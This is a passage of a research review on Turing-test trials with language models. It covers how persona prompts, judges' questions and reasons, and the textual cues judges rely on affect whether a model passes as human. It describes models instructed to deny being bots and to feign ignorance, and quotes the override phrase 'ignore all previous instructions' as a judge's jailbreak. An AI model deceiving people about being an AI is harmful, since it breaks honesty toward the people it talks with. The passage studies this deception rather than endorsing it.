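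Several things may explain such a large effect. Without other instructions, chatbots tend to give polite, complete and well-informed answers, which many judges expect from a machine. The persona removes those signs. Short messages also give judges less evidence, and a character who admits to knowing very little can answer a difficult question with "no idea". Goostman's programmers gained a similar advantage by making it a 13-year-old, but a language model can also stay in character when the conversation takes an unexpected turn.

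Researchers know less about which parts of the prompt matter. In 2023, Jones and Bergen varied the number of mistakes they asked for. A prompt that asked for some errors passed in 50% of games, and a version that asked for few passed in 35%. With another prompt, the rates were 24% and 20%. Yet changing only Dragon's temperature reduced its pass rate from 50% to 30%, a bigger difference than either of those. Most of these variants played fewer than 100 games, and they were not all online at the same time, so the experiments don't show how much typos contribute.

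Jones and Bergen answer the objection that the credit belongs to the people who wrote the prompt. They argue that every program needs instructions, including ELIZA, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt. They still consider the failure without a persona significant. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models could appear human but seemed less able to work out for themselves how to do so. This may already be changing. In the Finnish trial by Segersven and Henttonen, ChatGPT 5.2 passed with a persona prompt it had written itself, although the researchers added an instruction to match the length of the human's answers.

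### Trials in which judges did well

Judges in two other three-party trials had little trouble telling the model from the person. Temtsin and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, and 36 of their 37 judges (97%) identified it. Participants came to the laboratory, answered a question to confirm that they understood their role, and practised on a dummy chatbot. Each judge then sat between two laptops, one per witness, and talked for as long as they liked, which was 14 minutes on average. Finally, they used sticky notes to label one laptop "HUMAN" and the other "COMPUTER".

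In the second, much smaller trial, Restrepo Echavarría (2025) ran ten games with GPT-4, and judges identified it in nine. Giunti notes that these were seven-minute WhatsApp conversations, all with a single prompt, and considers ten games too few to show that the model fails. Judges who guessed would get nine right less than 1% of the time, so these judges almost certainly did better than chance, but it is unclear how much better because the 95% interval for their accuracy runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. The judges told Restrepo Echavarría that they recognised the machine because it answered more intelligently than the person, which the character in the persona prompts avoids doing.

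### Why the results differ so much

The model alone cannot explain the gap, because GPT-4-Turbo is closely related to the GPT-4 that passed in 54% of Jones and Bergen's games in 2024. The three-party format favours the judge, but not by enough to account for the difference. The d′ of 0.34 from 2024 corresponds to an accuracy of about 60% when judges see both witnesses, which is far below 97%.

The prompt can explain much more. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to answer in formal language, in up to two sentences, while frequently making grammatical errors and leaving out punctuation. Judges expect formal wording from a machine, and deliberate errors in formal sentences probably look odd. The closest comparison in the 2026 study is GPT-4o without a persona, which students identified in 83% of games. The remaining gap to 97% is small enough that chance could account for part of it, given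 that one trial had 54 games and the other 37.

Other details of the New Zealand trial may have helped the judges. The prompt instructed the model to wait before answering, to imitate thinking and typing. A language model cannot do this because the surrounding software controls when messages are sent, and unless that software added a pause, the replies would have arrived suspiciously fast. Jones and Bergen's software delayed each message according to its length. The model was also supposed to be a student at the judges' university, but its prompt contained no information about the campus or recent events.

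Conversation length seems to matter less than critics suggest. When games lasted 15 minutes instead of five, LLaMa's pass rate among Prolific workers fell from 65% to 56% and ELIZA's from 27% to 17%. The extra time may have helped judges, but both drops are small enough to be due to chance. In the five-minute study, judges were more accurate against LLaMa in longer games, but they could stop whenever they liked, so those games may have differed in other ways. When every game lasted 15 minutes, the number of messages made no difference.

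Temtsin and colleagues likewise report that duration had no effect on accuracy. Their data could hardly have shown an effect for the machine, though, because only one judge misidentified it. In the Finnish games, judges did no better than chance even though the games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but each judge asked only about five questions.

Students were more accurate than Prolific workers against all six machines, by between 6 and 21 percentage points. UC San Diego's account suggests that students could test each other on campus details and shared experiences, an advantage that judges in New Zealand also had. Even so, students picked GPT-4.5 over their fellow students in 69% of games. Jones and Bergen didn't offer a reward for correct verdicts, so judges with more at stake might do better.

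The prompt is the best-supported explanation for differences in judges' accuracy, because Jones and Bergen varied it while keeping everything else the same. The evidence about time, motivation and laboratory conditions comes mostly from comparing trials that differ in several ways. Nobody has had the same judges question models given the New Zealand prompt and models given the persona prompt, which would be the obvious way to settle the matter.

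### Do the passing trials follow Turing's rules?

Temtsin and colleagues argue that the trials machines passed were not proper Turing tests. They wrote before the 2026 study and mainly criticised the two-party games of 2023 and 2024. They object to the lack of a benchmark for such games and to the five-minute limit. Only 4 of the 74 games in their own trial ended within five minutes, which they take as a sign that judges want more time. They also think the persona prompt strongly resembles Goostman, and suspect that GPT-4 succeeded because of clever characterisation.

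Some of these objections do not apply to the 2026 study. It used two witnesses, and its longer games were within the 14 to 23 minutes that Temtsin and colleagues recommend for trials that compare a machine with chance. It did not include Turing's original game, in which a man pretends to be a woman. When Temtsin and colleagues ran that game, judges were right in 43% of cases, so to meet Turing's benchmark a machine has to keep judges' accuracy down to about that level. Judges were right in 41% of the 15-minute games against GPT-5, 44% of those against LLaMa, and 27% of the five-minute games against GPT-4.5. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different groups of people, but it suggests that Turing's benchmark would not have changed the verdict on GPT-4.5.

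The complaint about characterisation is harder to dismiss, because a superficial trick can make a machine seem more human than a real person. If judges associate careful writing with machines, a model that types in lower case will beat a person who happens to write in full sentences. Jones and Bergen argue that such tricks cannot be enough in a three-party test, where the machine has to seem more human than a real person rather than merely plausible. But they also suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old. The complaint weakens the case that passing demonstrates intelligence, but it does little to excuse the judges, who were free to ignore style and look for better evidence.

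### Newer models and other kinds of test

All the three-party trials described here used models from OpenAI or Meta, and none of the models is current. The newest model in a published text trial appears to be ChatGPT 5.2, which Segersven and Henttonen tested in May 2026. OpenAI published *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* in November 2026, about eleven months after GPT-5.2 came out. GPT-4.5, which has the highest three-party pass rate so far, came out in February 2025.

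Some evidence suggests that newer models are harder to detect. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, judges of written answers did worse against GPT-5 than against GPT-4. The trend is less clear in live conversation. Among Prolific workers, GPT-4.5's pass rate was 11 percentage points higher than LLaMa's in the five-minute games, while GPT-5's was only 4 points higher in the 15-minute games. GPT-5 may have been at a disadvantage because Jones and Bergen chose the prompt before they tested GPT-5. Even so, companies train models mainly to be useful assistants, and getting better at that doesn't necessarily make a model better at passing for a person.

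Judges may also do better when they can hear the witness. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that converse in speech, and human judges were right about 73% of the time. Di Maio and colleagues put 17 people and 19 language models into three-minute group chats of four participants each, without telling anyone how many of the others were human. Participants sometimes mistook models for people, but the trial included too few people to give a reliable error rate.

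## The questions judges ask and which of them work

Judges in these trials could write almost anything, and most made conversation. For the three-party study of 2026, Jones and Bergen sorted the judges' messages into types, counting a game under several types if the judge tried several approaches. The example questions below come from a similar scheme in their 2023 trial.

| Type of question | Example | Share of games in 2026 |
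|---|---|---|
| Small talk | What have you been up to? | 61% |
| Opinions, feelings, humour, experiences | Tell me a joke | 50% |
| Asking directly | Are you a bot? | 19% |
| Situational awareness | What's outside the window? | 13% |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Who is the president? | 12% |

Turing imagined judges asking about chess, arithmetic and poetry. Volunteers on the public website in 2023 asked knowledge or reasoning questions in 23% of a sample of 783 games and made small talk in 27%. In the 2024 trial with GPT-4, the shares were 13% and 36%, further from what Turing imagined. Jones and Bergen suggest that people may no longer see knowledge as a sign of being human, because computers now have so much of it. That is plausible, but the two groups of judges also differed. People who seek out a Turing test on social media may enjoy setting puzzles more than people who take part for money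 or course credit do.

### Which questions went with right verdicts

In the 2026 study, judges were most often right when they wrote something strange, such as random keystrokes or nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override a model's instructions (for example, "ignore all previous instructions"). Few judges did either. Judges were least often right when they asked about the weather or about human experiences, such as being in love.

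Questions about the weather also did poorly in the earlier trials. In 2023, they were among the least successful, along with questions about daily activities and opinions. But questions about human experience were among the most successful that year, as were jokes and messages in a language other than English. In 2024, Jones and Bergen found that judges were right in 75% of games in which they asked about human experiences, 78% of those in which they asked logic or maths questions, and 80% of those in which they accused the witness of being an AI. Across all witnesses in that trial, judges were right about 60% of the time.

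Questions about human experience may have done worse in 2026 than in earlier trials because the earlier trials included more weak machines. ELIZA was the witness in about a quarter of the judges' games in 2024, and in 2023 most of the games against machines involved prompts that did much worse than the best one. A question about falling in love easily exposes a program that can only repeat the judge's words. Jones and Bergen instead attribute the poor result in 2026 to models having trained on a great deal of text about love or the feeling of wind on one's face. That explanation is less likely, because GPT-4 had also trained on such text, and the same kind of question seemed to work against it.

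### When an answer is evidence

A question helps only if people and machines tend to answer it differently and the judge knows which answer to expect from each. Many natural questions don't help because people and machines tend to answer them similarly.

In the Finnish trial of Segersven and Henttonen, one judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. One witness recommended worrying less about other people's opinions and doing enjoyable things even if they were a bit embarrassing. The other recommended exercising earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge chose the first as the human because of a missing comma and a colloquial verb form. Segersven and Henttonen present this as typical of an approach that usually misled judges, so the first answer was presumably the model's. The judge relied on style because the content didn't show which witness was human. The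 second answer is more specific, but people give vague advice too, and a model could easily have come up with the Bitcoin joke.

In an invented example of a better question, a student judge asks a witness, who is supposed to attend the same university, which café near the psychology building closed last week. People and machines might answer as follows.

| Answer | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
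| Names the right café | 70% | 10% |
| Doesn't know or changes the subject | 25% | 70% |
| Names the wrong café | 5% | 20% |

If half of all witnesses are machines, the probability that a witness who names the right café is human is 70/(70 + 10), or about 88%. If the witness dodges the question, it is 25/(25 + 70), or about 26%. A judge who says "human" only after a right answer will be right 80% of the time. If the judge asks about the witness's weekend instead, and people and machines give the same mix of answers, reading the answers carefully won't raise accuracy above 50%.

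A persona prompt helps the model here, because a character who admits to knowing little can say "no idea" instead of guessing. If most of the real students hadn't noticed that the café was closed either, that answer would be nearly worthless as evidence.

The same reasoning explains why several questions work poorly. A judge who asks about the weather usually doesn't know where the witness is, and so can't check the answer. The 2023 prompts included a city and instructions to make an educated guess. Asking "are you a bot?" also works poorly, because the model has instructions not to admit it.

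Questions about the time or the news were among the more effective in 2023, even though Jones and Bergen put the current time and a list of recent headlines into the prompts. Such a list can't cover everything a person might have heard that morning. Judges also had some success with specialised subjects and foreign languages. They reasoned that another person was unlikely to share their unusual background, so a witness who kept up with them was probably a machine. Jones and Bergen later added an instruction to claim ignorance of any language the character didn't speak, which makes questions in foreign languages less useful.

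A judge can ask a good question and still reach the wrong verdict by misreading the answer. One judge in 2024 was completely certain that GPT-4 was a person because it had taken a while "to Google" Addis Ababa. But the software delayed all the model's replies, so the pause wasn't evidence that anyone was looking something up.

Unlike an ordinary question, a jailbreak is a command meant to override the model's prompt. It can sometimes work because the model receives its prompt and the judge's messages as parts of one long text. A person who receives the same command will probably be confused or amused, so the judge can identify a model that obeys. If the model stays in character and writes "what?", the judge learns very little. If a model obeys one time in five and the judge guesses in all other games, the judge will be right 60% of the time, which is useful but far from reliable.

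Nonsense may similarly expose a model by taking the conversation away from anything common in its training text. Unlike judges in the 1991 contest, those in the recent trials were allowed to type gibberish, but most chatted about their day.

### Judges chose their own questions

These accuracy figures don't prove that asking a particular question led judges to the right verdict, as Jones and Bergen acknowledged in both 2024 and 2026. Judges chose their own questions, and those who thought of typing nonsense may have been better at the game in general.

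If skilled judges favor certain questions, those questions could look much more effective than they are. Suppose one judge in five is skilled and is right in 70% of games whatever the question, while the rest are right in 45%. The skilled judges make odd remarks in half of their games, and the others in only 5%. Judges would then be right in 63% of the games that include an odd remark and 48% of the games that don't, even though the remarks have no effect.

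A second problem is that judges who already suspect a machine are more likely to accuse it of being one. The 80% accuracy for accusations in 2024 may therefore mean only that their suspicions were often right. The same could be true of typing nonsense, since a judge who has just received three irrelevant replies from ELIZA may have already made up their mind and start typing it out of irritation.

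The averages also combine games against very different machines. Logic questions may look effective in 2024 mainly because ELIZA cannot answer them. Many games contain several types of question, so a correct verdict in a game with small talk and a maths problem counts towards both.

To separate these explanations, experimenters would have to assign questions to judges at random, as Jones and Bergen proposed in 2024. Until then, the case for jailbreaks and nonsense rests partly on an independent reason to expect people and models to react differently to them. The case against asking about the weather is stronger than the case for any particular alternative, because weather questions did badly in two trials with different judges and models, and it is easy to see why.

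### Shared background

A judge who has something in common with the human witness can ask about things a stranger would not know. Such questions, for example about the latest slang or lunch spots on campus, may partly explain why students in the 2026 study did better than Prolific workers.

The details of the study fit this explanation only loosely. The model's prompt gave it some knowledge of the campus, and the gap in accuracy between students and Prolific workers was largest in games with questions about logic and maths or about current events, which don't require that knowledge. Students were also more accurate with every type of question but one, which suggests a general advantage. They asked more logic and maths questions, while Prolific workers more often asked about emotions or tried to get the witness to say something taboo. The human witnesses in the students' games were other students,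 who may have come across as more obviously human than Prolific workers did.

Segersven and Henttonen tested a broader kind of shared background. They expected Finnish judges to do well because models have seen relatively little Finnish and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. Earlier imitation games had also shown that even second-generation Finnish Somalis struggled to pass as members of the Finnish majority. Yet the judges did no better than chance. The trial was small and could have missed a moderate advantage, but it gives no sign of the large one the researchers expected.

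Members of a narrower community may ask better questions. In a pilot study reported in *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, Segersven and Arminen (2025) let rock climbers ask anything they thought would distinguish ChatGPT-4 from a fellow climber. The model passed in several areas of conversation, and according to Segersven and Henttonen it was fluent in climbing slang and facts. It failed on bodily experience, where it could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

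This seems to contradict the 2026 study, in which questions about human experience were among the worst. One difference is how well the judge can check the answer. Almost anyone can write a sentence about being in love that few judges would reject. But a climber who has been frightened high above their last bolt can ask what that does to someone's grip and know which answers sound wrong. Such a question more easily meets the second condition for usefulness, that the judge knows what answer to expect.

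The climbing result is still weak evidence that bodily experience is a dependable test. It comes from a pilot with an older model, and a model with a more detailed prompt or more climbing memoirs in its training text might do better. In the Finnish trial, judges relied on signs of physical or situated experience in 14 rounds of questions and did no better than chance in those rounds.

### Judging without asking

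If the right questions matter, a judge who can ask them should do better than someone who only reads the transcript. The judge can follow up on suspicious answers and see how long each reply takes, and also has more reason to pay attention. Rathi and colleagues tested this with displaced judges, who only read the transcripts.

The live judges came from a group of 111 students who played 616 games, sometimes as the human witness. Another 50 people from the same student population read 50 transcripts each. Rathi and colleagues ran half of the live games, had the first group of readers judge the transcripts, and then repeated both steps with the remaining games and readers, so that the live judges and the readers took part at about the same time.

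| | Live judges | Displaced judges |
|---|---|---|
| All verdicts right | 64% | 60% |
| People recognised as people | 71% | 73% |
| Machines recognised as machines | 60% | 53% |

Live judges and readers did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. Their sensitivity, calculated from these percentages, was also similar, with a d′ of about 0.8 for live judges and 0.7 for readers. Readers were somewhat more likely to answer "human", which reduced their accuracy because nearly two-thirds of the witnesses were machines.

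An earlier experiment by the same group found a gap of 16 percentage points between readers and live judges, but the two came from different populations. The newer experiment removes that problem, though it doesn't show that live questioning makes no difference. Judging by the reported test statistic, the data are still compatible with a true advantage of around ten points for live judges.

The comparison also doesn't show how much asking questions helps, because the readers could see the answers to questions that somebody else had asked. If a live judge gets a model to obey a jailbreak, everyone who reads the transcript can see it. The readers couldn't ask questions to pursue their own suspicions, but the small gap suggests that live judges made little use of that chance. This would fit the 2026 games, in which small talk was the most common approach.

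Readers and live judges also seem to have shared many mistaken ideas. Readers agreed with the original judge's verdict 68% of the time but were right only 60% of the time. In the earlier experiment, where the two groups came from different populations, they agreed 55% of the time. Rathi and colleagues suggest that people from similar backgrounds have similar expectations of humans and machines, so the readers might have asked much the same questions themselves.

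Both groups did particularly badly against GPT-4o with an informal persona that made spelling and grammar mistakes. The readers called it human 84% of the time, significantly more often than they called real people human. The live judges called it human 77% of the time. The readers identified ELIZA as a machine 88% of the time, and they called GPT-4o human only 30% of the time when its prompt just told it to persuade the judge that it was a person, so they were not simply calling everything human.

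## The reasons judges give for their verdicts

In all their trials, Jones and Bergen asked judges to explain their verdicts and then sorted the explanations into categories. Judges wrote far more about how a witness came across than about what the witness knew. In the 2023 trial, they coded 709 reasons by hand. Linguistic style, such as spelling and tone, accounted for 35% of the reasons, and social or emotional traits, such as humour and personality, for 27%. In the 2024 trial, these shares were 43% and 24%, with only 10% for knowledge and reasoning. In their three-party study of 2026, style again came first, at 27%, followed by the flow of the exchange, at 23%.

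The drop from 43% to 27% may reflect how the reasons were sorted rather than judges caring less about style. The 2024 scheme had no category for the flow of the exchange, so a remark like "the conversation went smoother" would have counted as style, and a complaint about dodged questions as a social trait. The sorting is also partly a matter of opinion. When two people labelled the same 100 games in 2024, only about half of their labels for the reasons matched, compared with about two-thirds of their labels for the judges' questions.

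### Typos, slang and tone

Many judges in 2026 gave very short reasons, such as "they had a typo". Judges usually, but not always, took mistakes and slang as signs that a witness was human. They often drew opposite conclusions from the same kind of behaviour, as some of the labels Jones and Bergen used for judges' reasons in 2024 show.

| Subject | Reasons for "human" | Reasons for "machine" |
|---|---|---|
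| Spelling and grammar | Has mistakes | Too perfect, or mistakes look fake |
| Tone | Informal or natural | Too formal or too informal |
| Length | Concise | Too long or too short |
| Manners | Impolite or unhelpful | Too polite or too rude |
| Knowledge | Expert or ignorant | Knows too much or too little |
| Reply speed | Slow or fast | Slow or fast |

The 2024 scheme lists "Ah, the endless grind" as an example of a suspicious tone, since it sounds like ChatGPT output meant to be relatable. Judges also distrusted witnesses who overdid a dialect by writing "mate" or "amigo". Jones and Bergen found similar contradictions in 2023 and concluded that the right style is subtle and that no single style will convince every judge.

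In 2023, judges often mentioned informal tone when they mistook a machine for a person, but rarely when they correctly recognised a person. The persona prompt, with its lower case and spelling mistakes, probably explains this. The human witnesses were told to convince the judge that they were human, but not how to write. The model may therefore have written more casually than many of the people, which would make casual writing a misleading sign.

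### Personality, backstory and evasion

The social and emotional reasons mostly concern whether the witness seemed like a particular person. One judge in 2024 was completely certain that GPT-3.5 was human because it seemed "very down to earth" and spoke naturally. Other judges decided that witnesses were machines because the witnesses seemed boring or generic. Jones and Bergen suggest that models seem generic because of how companies build them. A model learns to produce likely text, and further training steers it away from controversial opinions, so its replies may be typical of people in general without sounding like any one person.

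Humour and rudeness usually made a witness seem human. In 2026, some judges picked ELIZA as the human because "they were sarcastic". In 2023, some human witnesses pretended to be an AI for fun, and some judges gave this as their reason for calling them human.

A believable backstory seems to have been a better sign that someone was human. In 2023, judges often mentioned it when they correctly recognised a person, but not when they mistook a machine for a person. A few consistent details about a job or a home town may be harder to imitate than slang. But the prompts at the time gave models little more than a name, a city and some languages, so a model given a detailed life story might do better.

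Some judges thought that an unhelpful witness must be a person, while others thought that a witness who "kept avoiding questions" must be a machine. In 2026, verdicts that mentioned how a witness handled questions were among the most accurate. One judge complained that a witness "always asks question back", which is how ELIZA behaves. ELIZA was the machine in 13% of the games, and judges identified it 77% of the time, so those games may account for some of the accuracy. Evasiveness can also mislead judges, because it is normal for people to keep personal details from strangers. In 2024, one judge was certain that a real person was a machine, partly because the person wouldn't say where they grew up.

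### Not knowing something

The other reasons associated with accurate verdicts in 2026 were about gaps in knowledge. One judge picked a witness as the human because "They didn't know something that any AI should know". Another did so because the witness had made an error. As with questions, the judges who gave these reasons may have been more attentive than others.

This reasoning would have failed against older programs. Eugene Goostman couldn't say how many legs a camel has, and failing such a simple question was a good sign of a machine. The judge in 1991 who decided that nobody could know so much about Shakespeare was wrong because the programs of the time contained almost no factual information. Language models are trained on more text than anyone could read, and they can answer most factual questions a judge is likely to think of. People fail such questions more often, so a failure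 now suggests that the judge is talking to a person.

To hide this difference, a model has to pretend not to know things, and choose them well. It should probably not know the capital of Burkina Faso, but it should know what colour an apple is. The persona prompts help with this, but in 38% of the games in 2026 the machine was a language model without a persona. Those models had less reason to hide what they knew, so a witness's ignorance was probably most informative in those games. Jones and Bergen give the accuracy of each reason for all machines together, so it is unclear how reliably ignorance indicates a human when the machine has a good persona.

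Bergen told UC San Diego that the models won because they made mistakes like a human would, which raises the same doubt. If he is right, a judge who treats mistakes as proof of a person should often be wrong. Both findings could be true if the models imitated typing mistakes better than they imitated ignorance, or if the accurate verdicts came mainly from games against models without a persona, but Jones and Bergen did not test either explanation.

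### The Finnish trial

The Finnish trial of May 2026 shows judges' reasons in more detail because judges explained themselves after every question. Segersven and Henttonen recruited participants through a database at Tampere University and raffled four €50 gift cards among them. Of the 66 people who registered, 36 completed the online experiment. Each participant was a judge in one game while being a witness in another.

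The judge sent a question to another participant and to ChatGPT 5.2, and both answers appeared at the same time. The judge then picked the one they thought was human, rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and wrote a reason. After at least three rounds, the judge gave a final verdict on the whole conversation. The 36 games produced 178 judged exchanges.

This design removed two cues judges might otherwise have used. They saw both answers together, so reply speed couldn't help them. The model also had to match the length of the person's answer, so length was of little use. Segersven and Henttonen acknowledge that matching the length may have helped the model, but they didn't run any games without it.

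The identification ratio for the final verdicts was 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 means every verdict was right. In the separate exchanges, judges were right 66 times, wrong 70 times and undecided 42 times, for a ratio of −0.02.

This overall result does not show the large differences between the judges' approaches. Segersven and Henttonen sorted the exchanges by the main reason for the judge's decision, which was not always what the judge had asked about. A judge could ask about someone's tastes and then decide based on grammar. The 95% intervals in the table are rough estimates that assume the exchanges were independent and that judges were undecided equally often whatever they relied on.

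| What the judge relied on | Exchanges | Ratio | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known or presumed limits and habits of language models | 24 | 0.29 | −0.04 to 0.62 |
| Signs of a personal self, such as memories, tastes or feelings | 73 | 0.14 | −0.06 to 0.34 |
| Physical or situated experience | 14 | 0.00 | −0.46 to 0.46 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 | −0.68 to 0.45 |
| Language, such as slang, grammar or typos | 58 | −0.35 | −0.56 to −0.14 |

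Only the result for language is clearly different from chance, and it is worse. Without the 58 exchanges in which judges relied on language, the overall ratio would have been about 0.13 instead of −0.02. Language was also the most common reason in the first exchange, when half of the judges relied on it, and 30 of the 36 relied on it at least once.

The evidence for the two better approaches is weaker. Segersven and Henttonen compared each approach with all the other exchanges rather than with chance. In these comparisons, the advantage of looking for a personal self was just statistically significant (p = 0.043), while that of relying on the limits of models was not (p = 0.059), although they list it as significant in their summary table. With five approaches to compare, one result as strong as either of these could easily occur by luck.

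### How colloquial Finnish misled judges

In the exchange about advice to a ten-year-old self, the verb "mee", a colloquial form of "mene" ("go"), persuaded the judge. Segersven and Henttonen translate it as "gonna" to give a similar effect. The same answer also had "olis" where standard Finnish has "olisi" ("would be"). The other answer, with the tip about Bitcoin, was close to standard written Finnish.

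Sixteen judges explicitly gave colloquial language as a reason, in 23 exchanges, and always took it as a sign of a person. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times, a ratio of −0.57. If all 23 exchanges are among the 58 about language in the table, they account for about two-thirds of the excess of wrong verdicts over right ones in that group. The other 35 would then have a ratio of about −0.20, which could be due to chance.

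The judges' assumption was reasonable. In earlier imitation games, where people pretended to belong to a group they were not part of, language was consistently the most accurate cue because outsiders slipped up on local ways of speaking. But ChatGPT could write convincing colloquial Finnish, and it was prompted to write like someone between 18 and 35 who was used to typing quickly on a phone, with everyday expressions and the occasional incomplete sentence. The people who registered were 37 on average, and some of them may have written more carefully because they were taking part in a university study.

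A judge who took colloquial Finnish as a sign of the machine would have been right in 15 of the 17 exchanges in which judges reached a verdict. That rule would not be reliable in general, because a different prompt could make the model write formally. The finding resembles the one from 2023, when an informal tone often persuaded judges that a machine was human. In both trials, personal details seem to have been a better guide than style, though the Finnish evidence for this is weak.

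Judges who looked for a personal self at least once were less confident in their final verdicts than those who never did, even though that approach worked better than relying on language. In the 2023 trial, confident verdicts about machines were right more often than less confident ones, but confidence made no difference to accuracy when the witness was a person.

The Finnish trial is small, and the sorting of its reasons is uncertain. The 178 exchanges came from only 36 judges, about five from each, so one judge's habits could affect several results. A statistical model that allowed for this produced the same pattern. The two researchers initially disagreed about how to sort 69 of the exchanges (39%) before settling them by discussion. Their agreement score was 0.46, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Reclassifying a few exchanges could noticeably change the ratio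 for the limits of models, which is based on 24 exchanges. The result for language is more secure, but it comes from one model with one prompt.

### Whether judges know what persuaded them

Many judges in 2026 didn't name any feature of the conversation, and wrote things like "can just tell" or "I don't know why, it feels right". They may have been more candid than the others. A judge who mentions a typo has noticed it, but may have decided for another reason and then looked for something to write in the box. Style is easy to point to, and almost any style can seem suspicious to someone who has already decided that the witness is a machine. This could explain why judges called witnesses both too formal and too informal, although they may also have had different ideas about how people write.

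Even a judge who tries to answer honestly may be unable to tell which features of a witness's messages influenced the verdict. The persona prompts produce short messages, lower-case letters, slang and typos all at once. If a judge finds such a witness convincing and mentions the typos, the short messages may have influenced the verdict most. The judge cannot check this, having never seen the same conversation without the typos.

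Zhao and colleagues treat relying on a cue and being able to report it as two separate abilities. They measure reliance by comparing judges' choices with features of the text.

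## Which cues sway judges and which ones reveal a machine

If judges say "machine" more often when a text is long, length is probably influencing them, whether or not they mention it. In the lens model, this pattern is called cue use. The same texts can be used to check cue validity, which here means whether machines actually write longer texts than people do.

### Two regressions on the same texts

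The usual tool is logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from several measurements at once. Researchers first turn each text into numbers, such as its word count and its rate of typos. They then fit two equations to the same numbers:

log odds that the judge says "machine" = b<sub>0</sub> + b<sub>1</sub> × length + b<sub>2</sub> × typos + …

log odds that a machine wrote the text = a<sub>0</sub> + a<sub>1</sub> × length + a<sub>2</sub> × typos + …

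The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If b<sub>1</sub> is positive, judges become more suspicious as texts get longer, other features being equal. If a<sub>1</sub> is positive, longer texts really are more likely to come from a machine. A cue helps judges when its two weights have the same sign and misleads them when the signs are opposite. If b is large and a is close to zero, the cue is empty, because it sways judges but carries little or no information. If a is large and b is close to zero, judges are overlooking a useful cue.

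The method covers only features that researchers thought to measure, and it can't prove that a feature caused the verdicts. For example, texts with many typos may also be chattier. If researchers measure typos but not chattiness, the equation's estimate for typos will also include the effect of chattiness.

### Valid, reversed and empty cues in online profiles

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) ran the first large study to use the method on language models, *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*. They collected self-introductions from profiles on Airbnb, the dating site OkCupid and the freelancing platform Guru, and trained GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early language models from OpenAI, to write similar ones. Across six experiments, 4,600 participants read about a dozen profiles each and rated them on a scale from "definitely AI-generated" to "definitely human-written".

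In the three main experiments, half of the profiles came from a model, and participants were right 50% to 52% of the time. A bonus for accuracy made no difference. Some participants in the dating experiment could earn an extra $3, about twice their basic pay, by getting at least 9 of 12 profiles right. They were right 51.6% of the time, compared with 51.4% for the others. Feedback didn't help either. In the freelance experiment, participants who learned after each rating whether they had been right scored 51.2%, and those who did not scored 50.3%. However, the feedback covered at most 12 profiles and didn't explain what had given a profile away.

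Participants agreed with one another slightly more than they would have by chance, so they were not simply guessing. Much of that agreement must have come from shared mistakes, because they were hardly ever right more often than wrong.

To find these mistakes, Jakesch and colleagues computed about 180 features of the profiles. They also had 1,300 other people mark which profiles were nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical, since software couldn't judge this reliably. After narrowing the list to 15 features, they fitted the two regressions. The table gives some of the results as odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means the feature was associated with "machine", and a ratio below 1 with "human".

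| Feature of the profile | Judges suspected AI | AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| Repetition | 1.08 | 1.47 |
| Conversational words | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Grammatical problems | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| Rare word pairs | 1.04 | 0.67 |
| Long words | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Contractions | 0.95 | 1.13 |
| First-person pronouns | 0.93 | no clear link |
| Family words | 0.91 | no clear link |
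| Greater length | 0.90 | no clear link |

The first three cues helped distinguish machines from people, and judges read them correctly, but repetition was much stronger evidence of a machine than their verdicts reflected. Judges read the next four cues backwards. Grammatical problems, rare word pairs and long words made them suspect a machine, although all three were more common in profiles by people. The result for rare word pairs is unsurprising, because language models tend to choose likely words, and the software that produced the Airbnb profiles excluded the least likely ones at every step. The last three cues did not help distinguish machines from people. Judges were more likely to think a person had written a profile if it mentioned a family or used "I" a lot, but the models, trained on real profiles, wrote that way just as often.

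Jakesch and colleagues also tested how well judges could have done with the valid cues alone. Their rule labelled a profile as AI if at least a third of the people who had checked it found it nonsensical or repetitive. These checkers had not been asked whether a person or an AI wrote the profiles, yet the rule was right 58.8% of the time. The judges were right 51.7% of the time, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because the rule combined the opinions of two or three people. A single checker called 13.6% of the AI profiles and 9.6% of the human ones nonsensical, and called 12.7% of the AI profiles and 7.1% of the human ones repetitive. With differences that small, a rule based on one checker's opinion would be right about 55% of the time at best.

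Mistaken beliefs therefore explain only part of the judges' failure. A profile of 30 to 90 words contains few strong cues, and the judges applied even their mistaken beliefs inconsistently. A model with all the selected features correctly predicted only 57.6% of their verdicts, so most of the variation came from something else, such as personal taste, unmeasured features or chance.

### Profiles selected to match judges' beliefs

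Even weak predictions of judges' verdicts are enough to pick out AI profiles that judges call human more often than real ones. In three follow-up experiments, Jakesch and colleagues generated many new profiles with the same models and ranked them by how likely judges were predicted to call them human. They drew 100 profiles from the top fifth for each experiment. New participants called these profiles human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for profiles by real people and 51.6% for ordinary AI profiles. In the freelance setting, they called 71% of the selected profiles human.

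Judges did worse than chance at telling the selected profiles from real ones (d′ of about −0.36). The selected profiles came from the same language models as the ordinary ones, so this result did not require a better model. It also supports the regression's account of cue use, because profiles with the supposedly persuasive features did persuade new judges. But it doesn't show which features persuaded them, because the selected profiles differed from the others in many ways.

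Nonsense and repetition were common faults in GPT-2 and GPT-3, but today's models rarely write nonsense in a short profile, so the valid cues from 2023 are of limited use now. The more lasting result is that many people can find a cue convincing even when it is uninformative or misleading.

### What judges could have seen in answers from GPT-4 and GPT-5

Zhao and colleagues made the same comparison for GPT-4 and GPT-5. They measured encoding (the information about the source in the text) and readout (how a judge uses that information), and also meta-readout (how well the judge's explanation describes that readout). A judge may weigh the right features but describe them wrongly, or use a poor method and describe it accurately.

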